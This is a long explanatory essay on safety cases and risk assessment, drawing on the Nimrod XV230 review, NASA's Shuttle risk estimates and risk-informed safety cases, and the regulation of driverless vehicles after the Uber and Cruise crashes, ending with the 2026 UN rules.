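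*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the review's chapter on the ministry, describes what followed. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years while being repeatedly reorganised. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and lost the inspectorate that had produced the warning. The Nimrod MR2, XV230's version, should have left service in 2006, but its replacement was late, so the ministry had to keep the MR2 flying longer.

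These changes removed much of what a safety management system needs, including senior people whose main job was safety and the staff needed to follow up incidents. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressure partly explained the project team's failures but thought it did not excuse them. He criticised ten people, including two heads of the logistics organisation.

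The evidence that the cuts caused the bad safety case is less direct than the evidence of its errors. BAE Systems and QinetiQ also did poor work, and they were outside the ministry's reorganisation. However, a project team with more time and closer supervision would have had a better chance of noticing the errors, because it only had to read the safety case to find them.

### The "risk case"

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft, and the Military Aviation Authority reproduces his general complaints about military safety cases. He said that consultants, who had sometimes never seen the aircraft, wrote long, repetitive documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring wear and age. In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared the documents. Auditors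 checked whether people had followed the process but paid little attention to whether the safety case was right.

The Nimrod's safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester. At RAF Kinloss, the Scottish base the Nimrods flew from, operators did not know the original safety case existed. The aircrew who knew when the duct was in use therefore had no chance to correct the document. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and argued that such documents were dangerous because they gave people false confidence.

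Haddon-Cave proposed replacing the safety case with a "risk case", which the ministry would write itself. It would follow six principles, which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists as succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The new name was meant to counter the bias that Leveson warned about, by making the author ask what could make the aircraft unsafe. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry that he had also wanted people to use less PowerPoint, because it led audiences "to watch rather than think".

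The fact that 40 per cent of the hazards were still open would have been harder to overlook in a shorter document that gave the figure near the beginning. Writing the document in-house would have been more difficult than shortening it. The ministry had been losing aircraft engineers for years, according to the review, and operators cannot replace a designer's knowledge of how the fuel system works.

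### What the ministry adopted

The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised on the day the review came out, in a statement carried by Wired-Gov. In a 2013 speech to the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The main result was the Military Aviation Authority, which DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, describes as providing independent regulation. The authority is separate from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, but it is part of the MOD and so less independent than the civilian regulators of railways and offshore platforms.

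The ministry also made named people in the military chain of command responsible for risk to life. These aviation duty holders sit at three levels: senior, operating and delivery. When an aircraft enters service, its operating duty holder takes over the safety case and must show that the risks are tolerable and ALARP. This officer commands the people who fly the aircraft and can limit what they do with it. An equipment team like the one that signed off the Nimrod's hazards still supplies evidence but no longer owns the whole safety case.

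Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD and other authorities reviewed the idea of a risk case and rejected it. They also stress that Haddon-Cave intended the risk case to replace the safety case, so an organisation that keeps both is doing something he did not propose.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual suggests why the ministry kept the safety case. It treats hazard management as essential but adds that this "does not deliver an argument in itself". A military safety case also has to cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, compliance with regulations, the reliability of the evidence, and the safety management system. Its overall claim is that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. A list of well-managed risks would support that claim but would not show, for example, that the crews are properly trained.

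The manual also explains why one person should own the whole argument. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make their own argument. This works because airliners do much the same job every day, but military aircraft are given new jobs. The Nimrod, for example, was built to patrol the sea, but XV230 was lost over landlocked Afghanistan.

Much of what Haddon-Cave recommended therefore survived under the old name. The ministry wanted operators involved, a clear argument, and a short report summarising the evidence. But changing who owned the safety case was not enough to stop people treating it as paperwork. The new regulator's own audits found that military safety cases were still often collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. Staff also confused the assessment of the equipment with the safety case for the whole operation.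 The regulator commissioned research on these problems, and the results came in 2016, seven years after the review.

The idea also continued outside the armed forces. Sujan et al. (2016) suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) keeps the name "safety case" but presents a method in which the person writing the case looks for ways the system may not be safe.

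### Does the loss count against combining the tools?

One can read the Nimrod's history as a case against combining the tools. The probability rating made H73 look tolerable, the hazard log recorded the rating, the safety case relied on the log, and QinetiQ's signature made the package look independently checked. People later in the process had more documents to trust and so less reason to look at the aircraft. Without a safety case, the duct would still have been dangerous, but no document would have credited the bay with fire suppression. The rupture on XV227 might then have caused more alarm, though nobody can know that.

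The other reading is that the people involved used each tool badly. The design flaws were much older than the safety case. The information needed to find them was available from aircrew, maintenance records and the aircraft itself, and a programme with working links would have brought it together. If the analyst had asked a Nimrod crew when the duct was hot, the probability rating would have been hard to defend.

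The second reading, that people applied the method badly, is better supported, but it can become an excuse because somebody can say it after any accident. It is useful only if the bad work is visible beforehand, as it was here. In 2004, anyone with access to the reports could have counted the open hazards and asked which reviewers had read the reports and whether any aircrew had taken part.

The Nimrod programme linked its tools only in that each document used results from another, and nobody tested those results before passing them on. An organisation that has no time for such checks may be safer with fewer documents. A single page listing H73 as open would have been more useful to the project team than a finished safety case that called it tolerable.

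## The Space Shuttle and NASA's risk-informed safety case: joining numbers to an argument

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely they had thought such a loss was.

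### Estimates a thousand times apart

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

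The historical record supported the engineers. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He thought great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA replied that those rockets had been unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

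He also made a rough allowance for problems nobody had found yet. The Shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, but he guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess works out to at least one surprise per 500 engine-missions. NASA's managers put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 100,000.

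The Shuttle's 24 successful flights before the accident could not settle the argument. At 95 per cent confidence, they showed only that the probability of a loss was below about 12 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.12$$

The flights had also produced warnings. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier missions, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge would likewise mean that the design had failed, not that the bridge had a safety factor of three.

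NASA had relaxed its rules for the engines in a similar way. It originally wanted two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine it was certifying. It later applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then it limited one set of turbine blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had first found cracks. By the end, officials counted a blade as failed only if it had broken through, and by that definition no engine had failed.

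### What the early estimates left out

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin and colleagues, 2011) used NASA's latest probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate what the risk had been at each launch. A PRA uses fault trees and event trees to add up the probabilities of all the accident sequences the analysts have identified. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) compared these estimates of launch risk with earlier ones.

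| Assessment | Basis | Probability of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, but did not combine the parts of the vehicle | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRAs of the improved Shuttle | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
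| 2011, looking back | The first flight, in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

The last figure also comes from a model. If each of the first 24 flights had carried a risk of 1 in 12, NASA would have had only a 12 per cent chance of completing them all without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may be somewhat pessimistic. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

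The 1995 assessment covered the engines, the boosters and only three systems of the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. A wider scope might not have been enough, because both Shuttle accidents involved interactions between parts. On Challenger, hot gas from a booster reached the external fuel tank. Columbia broke up in 2003, killing another seven people, after insulating foam from the tank had punctured the orbiter's wing during launch. Tests of one subsystem at a time tend to miss such interactions, and NASA could not afford enough full-scale tests to find them all.

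NASA knew before the Challenger and Columbia accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, so Benjamin and colleagues call these risks underappreciated rather than unknown. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what even a detailed probabilistic risk assessment would have shown at the time.

The risk fell and later rose again. According to the retrospective model, the redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 per cent. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam because of a federal directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent. A risk assessment from before the change would have been out of date, like the pressure-vessel calculation after the planner lengthened the test interval.

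### A safety case with the calculation inside it

NASA set out a new approach in its System Safety Handbook. The first volume, NASA (2011), covers how to divide safety objectives into smaller ones, turn them into claims and support the claims with evidence. The second, NASA (2014), gives detailed guidance. NASA had usually identified and controlled hazards one at a time. The System Safety Handbook also calls for analysis of the total risk and of interactions between subsystems.

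NASA's risk-informed safety case involves two parties. The provider builds or operates the system and writes the safety case. The acquirer, a part of NASA, sets the requirements and evaluates the case. Both must be satisfied that the system meets a minimum level of safety and is "as safe as reasonably practicable", a standard similar to ALARP. A spacecraft that meets the minimum can still fail the "reasonably practicable" standard if a cheap safety improvement is available.

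The acquirer breaks these two principles down into objectives specific enough to check, and negotiates those objectives with the provider. The provider's safety case must address each objective with claims and evidence. One branch of the argument might end in a claim that the calculated probability of losing the crew is below its limit, with a PRA as evidence. That claim depends on others, for example that the model covers the whole system, that qualified people built it, and that its results agree with the tests. Other branches concern whether managers prioritised safety and whether the organisation responds to new information. Test results, staff qualifications and design margins can count as evidence.

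NASA calls the result a risk-informed safety case. The provider must search for ways the system could fail before arguing that it is safe despite them. This order is meant to guard against the bias towards favourable evidence that Leveson and Haddon-Cave warned about.

An independent team evaluates the case on the acquirer's behalf at each key decision point, when NASA decides whether a project may enter its next phase. The evaluators check the evidence behind each claim and look for flaws in the argument. They can ask for more information before rating the case acceptable or unacceptable. One programme may need several partial cases. For the Shuttle, NASA would have expected separate cases for repairing the Hubble telescope and for visiting the space station, so that a manager could approve one mission and refuse the other.

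If the case falls short, the two parties may negotiate design changes or extra controls, but they may also agree to relax the safety requirement that the system failed to meet. This is a weakness in the procedure, and it is uncomfortably close to what happened with the turbine blades. The parties must at least record the relaxed requirement in a memorandum and in the final safety case, where later readers can see it.

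### Working out the margin

A PRA adds up only the accident sequences that analysts have put into it. NASA therefore wants the acquirer to leave a margin between the calculated risk and the highest total risk it will tolerate. If $r$ is the ratio of the missing risk to the calculated risk, then

$$P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{calculated}} \times (1 + r).$$

Suppose a new spacecraft has a calculated risk of 1 in 300 per flight, and history suggests that such calculations miss half the true risk. The missing half is as large as the calculated half, so $r = 1$ and the total is

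$$\frac{1}{300} \times 2 = \frac{1}{150}.$$

The provider may claim 1 in 150 as its best estimate of the total risk, but not the 1 in 300 that the model produced. The spacecraft would just meet a limit of 1 in 150 but would fail a limit of 1 in 200, which would require a calculated risk of 1 in 400 or lower.

"Half" is a favourable assumption for a new system. Benjamin and colleagues suggest ratios based on past programmes, most of which were for rockets. The last column of the table below applies each ratio to the same spacecraft.

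| Ratio $r$ | Conditions | Main precedent | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | Several mature launch vehicles | 1 in 300 |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, open management | Delta rocket | 1 in 150 |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and open management | The Shuttle, if NASA had made its post-Columbia improvements from the start | 1 in 100 |
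| About 4 | As above, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, and management is hierarchical | The Shuttle as NASA flew it | 1 in 60 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, with safety well behind cost or schedule | Early Soyuz and Molniya rockets | 1 in 30 |

These ratios apply only if the provider has done a full PRA. A provider that deliberately leaves out important sources of risk would need a larger margin.

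The margin should shrink as flights reveal problems and engineers fix them. In the four programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined most closely, the probability of a loss halved after roughly 40 flights. NASA therefore sets a threshold for the first flights and a stricter goal for later ones.

### Keeping the case true between reviews

Once NASA accepts a safety case, the project's risk managers must also monitor the commitments in it. The provider lists the safety-critical items, which here include procedures and management practices as well as hardware, and the analysis helps determine what to measure. Engineers also study anomalies for signs of a possible accident, even after a successful flight.

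Suppose that NASA's limit on the total risk is 1 in 150, so the spacecraft's calculated risk may be no higher than 1 in 300. After ten flights, an engineer discovers a failure sequence with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The calculated risk becomes

$$\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{231},$$

which breaks the requirement. The spacecraft is no more dangerous than it was the day before, because the sequence was there all along. But the provider now has to add a control and recalculate, or refer the problem to more senior managers. They may relax the requirement on the calculated risk if changes in the organisation justify a smaller margin. On the Shuttle, officials treated each flight that survived O-ring erosion as a reason to accept the next one.

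The project also uses risk management to choose between remedies. It compares their effects on safety, cost, schedule and performance, because a control that adds too much weight may create a problem elsewhere. The decision-maker should consider the safety case and its evaluation but does not have to follow either. NASA calls this a "risk-informed" decision, and someone still has to take responsibility for it.

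### Commercial Crew and Starliner

In 2014 NASA described the handbook as a vision of how its safety work might look in about ten years, and planned to introduce it gradually and test it in pilot studies. It expected the method to cost about 1 per cent of a system's lifetime budget, but had not yet confirmed this in practice. NASA has since updated its risk management handbook (NASA, 2024), and its *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (2025) extended the approach beyond safety to mission success.

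The Commercial Crew Program is a good example of the approach in use. NASA, the acquirer, pays the providers, SpaceX and Boeing, to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA required the probability of losing the crew to be no more than 1 in 270 for a mission of up to 210 days. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) uses SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket to develop a way of updating reliability estimates as flight experience accumulates.

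A limit of this kind is only part of a risk-informed safety case. Benjamin and colleagues note that NASA's policies had encouraged PRA without requiring a margin for the risk it misses. If a new spacecraft had a calculated risk of 1 in 270 and the missed risk were just as large, its total risk would be 1 in 135. If the missed risk were four times the calculated risk, as it was for the Shuttle, the total would be 1 in 54. NASA's outside safety panel warned in its 2014 report that the actual risk of the Orion capsule and its rocket could be significantly higher than the "advertised" one. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office found that different parts of NASA assessed the Commercial Crew figure in different ways.

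Boeing's Starliner made its first crewed flight in June 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station. The crew docked safely after four of the five recovered. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA went ahead with the crewed flight.

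Engineers spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground. Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the crew home, but NASA's managers thought the thrusters' behavior was too uncertain. In August they decided to return the capsule empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

The safe landing does not show that NASA was wrong, since a capsule with a 5 per cent chance of disaster would land safely 19 times out of 20. NASA could decide without an exact probability because it had lost confidence in a claim that the return depended on, and another spacecraft was available.

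NASA released its investigation report in February 2026. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in the tests that qualified the hardware for flight, mistakes by leaders and a poor working culture. Several of these causes resemble the conditions that call for a larger margin in the table above, and a PRA of the thrusters would not normally include them.

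### Objections to the margin

The margin can be criticised as a guess, and NASA largely concedes this, writing of "high uncertainty and corresponding arbitrariness". The ratios rest on a few programmes, and analysts had done no PRA for most of the early rockets. Such ratios also depend heavily on the choice of data. In nuclear power, three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years suggest a core-melt rate four times what a well-known 1975 study predicted, but counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents, raises the ratio to ten. Dezfuli also managed the handbook project, so the paper with the ratios is not independent support for the handbook.

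NASA replies that leaving out the margin means assuming the missing risk is negligible, which is also a guess and a worse one. It already adds reserves to estimates of cost, schedule and mass, because those estimates tend to be too low. This is a good argument for having a margin, but it makes the size of NASA's margin look odd. Projects set cost and schedule reserves for 70 per cent confidence, while the safety margin is only a best estimate. NASA explains that a high-confidence figure would be hard to justify. It adds that excess mass or cost can stop a mission, whereas the implications of exceeding a safety limit are less clear-cut, though the crew might disagree with this second reason.

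A programme also has an incentive to choose a small ratio. The choice between 2 and 4 depends largely on whether cost competes with safety and whether managers listen, and few managers will say that they don't listen. The independent evaluators should therefore choose the ratio.

Multiplication causes another problem. Benjamin and colleagues defend it on the grounds that many safety improvements also reduce risks nobody has identified. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting the orbiter in space for foam damage, and the inspections could also find damage from tiny meteoroids. They admit that this does not work for a narrow fix. Suppose an engineer removes one known failure and halves the calculated risk from 1 in 300 to 1 in 600. With $r = 1$, the formula gives a new total of 1 in 300. But if the fix did nothing about the missing risk, that remains at 1 in 300, and the true total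 is

$$\frac{1}{600} + \frac{1}{300} = \frac{1}{200}.$$

Other critics worry that a number will dominate the argument. A manager can remember "1 in 300" more easily than twenty claims about testing and staff, and may treat it as a measurement. NASA responds by treating the PRA as one kind of evidence among several, requiring good engineering practice whether or not the PRA shows a benefit, and leaving the final decision to a person. This prevents a flight from being approved by calculation alone, but it also lets a manager overrule a sound objection. Before Challenger, NASA's managers could consult engineers who put the risk near 1 in 100. An independent evaluator could have made the managers explain why they preferred 1 in 100,000, but under NASA's handbook they could still have decided to launch.

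## Driverless vehicles: from the 2018 Uber crash to the UN rules of 2026

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. Uber's self-driving division had no safety management system (SMS) at the time. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which require an SMS and a safety case.

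### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. It reconstructed what the car's software had done before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched her classification between "vehicle" and "other" |
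| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it missed that she was moving steadily across the road.

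Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms kept making the car brake hard. They relied on the employee to act during that second, but the car gave no warning until the delay was over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision by then, the car was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

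$$\frac{19.2^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 26 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The car was about 50 metres away when it first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, and about 22 metres away when the delay began. Hard braking at that point would have cut the speed of the impact from 39 mph to less than 20 mph, ignoring the moment the brakes take to respond.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

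The employee in the car was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars some months before the crash. Cameras recorded the remaining one, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

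An analyst building a fault tree could not treat the software's failure and the employee's failure as independent, because the better the software usually drives, the less likely the employee is to be watching when it fails.

The NTSB recommended that Uber complete an SMS with the same four components that ICAO requires in aviation.

### What Uber built afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed in Pittsburgh, it put two employees in each car, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also began to build a safety management system.

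In July 2019 Uber published a safety case framework, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim was that its self-driving vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims supported it: that they were proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something broke, continuously improving, resilient against misuse and unavoidable events, and trustworthy. An SMS would supply much of the evidence for the "continuously improving" claim.

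Uber published the claims in its safety case without the evidence, so outsiders could not check whether the company had proved them. It never had to complete the case for a driverless service, because it sold its self-driving division to a rival, Aurora, in a deal that closed in January 2021. Aurora organised its own safety case around the same five principles and began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025.

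### UL 4600 and its indicators

A company that writes its own safety case may leave out whatever it has not thought of, as Uber's designers left out people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. UL, a safety standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 to address this problem. It is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, and its main author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

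UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology, a road test or a maximum crash rate. The safety case must include claims about, among other things, the hazards and their risks, how the vehicle perceives and predicts, how it deals with people inside and outside it, how engineers tested it, what happens when parts fail, and how the owner will maintain it. Under each heading, the standard lists prompts, which are topics the author has to consider. The author must address the mandatory prompts, may omit a required one only if it cannot apply to the product, and may omit a highly recommended one only with a reason. The other prompts are optional. The standard also lists pitfalls, which are bad arguments to avoid. An assessor independent of the author then checks whether the case covers what it should.

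The standard's prompts help a company remember what to consider, but the company can still answer each of them badly. The standard also has safety performance indicators, which let a company check its claims against data from the road.

Suppose a safety case claims that the cars will kill no more than one pedestrian per billion miles. The fleet drives 2 million miles a month, so at that rate the company would wait about 42 years, on average, for the first death. It needs something that happens more often. The engineers choose late detections, in which the car notices a pedestrian too late to stop with normal braking. From simulations they estimate that one late detection in 1,000 would kill someone. The claim then holds only if late detections happen no more than once per million miles:

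$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9} \text{ deaths per mile}$$

At that limit, the fleet should average two events a month. The company sets the threshold at six, and one month it records six. If the true average were two, the chance of six or more in a month would be 1.7 per cent, so the company has to reopen the claim. If the true rate is three per million miles, the cars are three times as dangerous as the safety case allows. Without the indicator, the company would learn this only from a death, which would still take about 14 years on average.

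The figure of one in 1,000 is the weakest point, because it is also a claim and needs its own evidence. A car can't count the pedestrians it fails to detect, so somebody has to review the recordings to find them. This indicator would also have missed the fault in Tempe, because the car detected Herzberg early enough but then kept reclassifying her. The company would need a second indicator that counted changes of classification.

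Some research supports using near misses in this way. In October 2026, the European Commission described to UN experts indicators tested on American records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. But the records come from human drivers, and software may get into dangerous situations in different ways.

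### Cruise: the car that moved again

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, looked much better prepared than Uber had been. Its 2022 safety report described an SMS and a safety case, and California had allowed it to charge for rides in driverless cars. By the autumn of 2023 its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver.

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her at nearly 19 mph and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of where she was. The car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

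Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block a fire engine. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state a car should reach after a problem. In this case, pulling over was a control for one hazard but created another. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, thought that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

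Cruise never published its full safety case, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentioned a person under the car. Cruise either missed the hazard or trusted the software to recognise it. Data from the road would probably not have helped, because Cruise later estimated that its old software could cause a serious injury of this kind once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and the fleet had driven only 5 million. Somebody had to identify the hazard beforehand by asking what the car should do if it hit a person and did not know where they were.

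Cruise then failed as an organisation. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings Cruise's staff tried to show the full video without explaining it, but the internet connection was poor, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The company's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, also left it out. A law firm hired by Cruise found poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators, but Cruise was paying the firm, which is a reason for caution about its findings.

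California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Cruise could correct the software fairly easily, but regaining the regulators' trust was harder, because a safety case is of little use to a regulator who suspects that the company leaves things out. An SMS is supposed to get bad news from engineers to the people who must act on it. At Cruise, many people inside the company knew the bad news, but nobody passed it on to the regulator.

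### The UN rules

The UN rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body in Geneva where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. It adopted identical requirements twice because its members belong to two treaties (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The requirements cover vehicles that do all the driving themselves in at least some conditions, and exclude driver assistance.

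UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include Japan, Britain and the countries of the European Union. Most members use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, and other members accept that approval. The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, Canada and China. The 1998 treaty involves no mutual recognition, and each country decides how to put the regulation into national law.

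No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. It becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

The general standard is that the automated driving system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' lobby, quotes the draft. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the same draft, quotes some of the requirements for driving:

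- "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision"
- "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity"

Another clause would have mattered in San Francisco, where a driverless car drove off with a person underneath it. The clause requires the vehicle to protect people after a collision by "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that such an agent may take a long time to arrive in much of the United States. That is true, but a long wait is a smaller problem than dragging someone under the car.

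None of these clauses contains a number. To show that it meets them, the manufacturer has to carry out four connected duties, which the table describes for a country with type approval.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development until the vehicles leave the road | Internal and external auditors, and the approval authority |
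| Credible testing | Combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that the results can be trusted | The approval authority |
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | An independent reviewer, then the approval authority |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Watch the fleet, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them | The authority that receives the reports |

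The SMS rules include a risk management process much like ISO 31000's and extend to suppliers. The testing rules are strict about simulation because a manufacturer can simulate far more miles than it can drive. The manufacturer must show that the simulator represents the real vehicle well enough for the purpose, state the simulator's limits, and document the qualifications of the people who run it.

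The safety case consists of a description of the system, a safety concept and the argument itself. It must define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the vehicle may drive itself. As in the offshore regimes, the authority reads the safety case before operation starts. It can ask for demonstrations or more evidence and run its own tests.

### How a crash reopens the case

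Suppose an approved robotaxi hits a cyclist at dusk, and the cyclist sees a doctor. The car must carry a data recorder, so the manufacturer can find out what the system detected and did. Under the draft, an injury that receives medical attention is reportable, so the manufacturer reports the crash to the authority and investigates the cause. It finds that the cameras picked up the bicycle late in low sun. The hazard analysis had treated low sun as a minor problem, and the safety case contains a claim that the car detects cyclists in time throughout its operational design domain.

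The manufacturer now has to correct the hazard analysis and either improve the software or stop the cars from driving in low sun. It then has to test the change and revise the claim. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), guidance on the rules links monitoring and reporting to analysis, then to system updates and continuous improvement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that another proposed passage would have manufacturers monitor the vehicle through safety performance indicators and evaluate the SMS as well. In this example, evaluating the SMS would mean asking why nobody had studied low sun more carefully.

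Monitoring should reveal problems before anyone is injured. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that it should give an early sign when a vehicle no longer behaves like the one that passed the assessment. Manufacturers send new software to cars already on the road, so a car that hits a cyclist may be running different software from the version the authority approved.

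The loop depends on finding a cause, which is harder with newer designs. In an end-to-end system, one AI model does everything from reading the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan warned the UN experts in October 2026 that the workings of such systems are hard to see, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs). In Tempe, the NTSB could say how the software had classified what it detected at each moment. An end-to-end system might leave no such record, in which case the manufacturer would not know which claim to reopen.

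### Why not a driving test?

Governments have traditionally regulated cars with fixed tests, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

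A fixed test covers a few situations, and a manufacturer can tune its software to them. Driving until the statistics are convincing takes too long. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. After a major software update, someone would have to justify counting the earlier miles.

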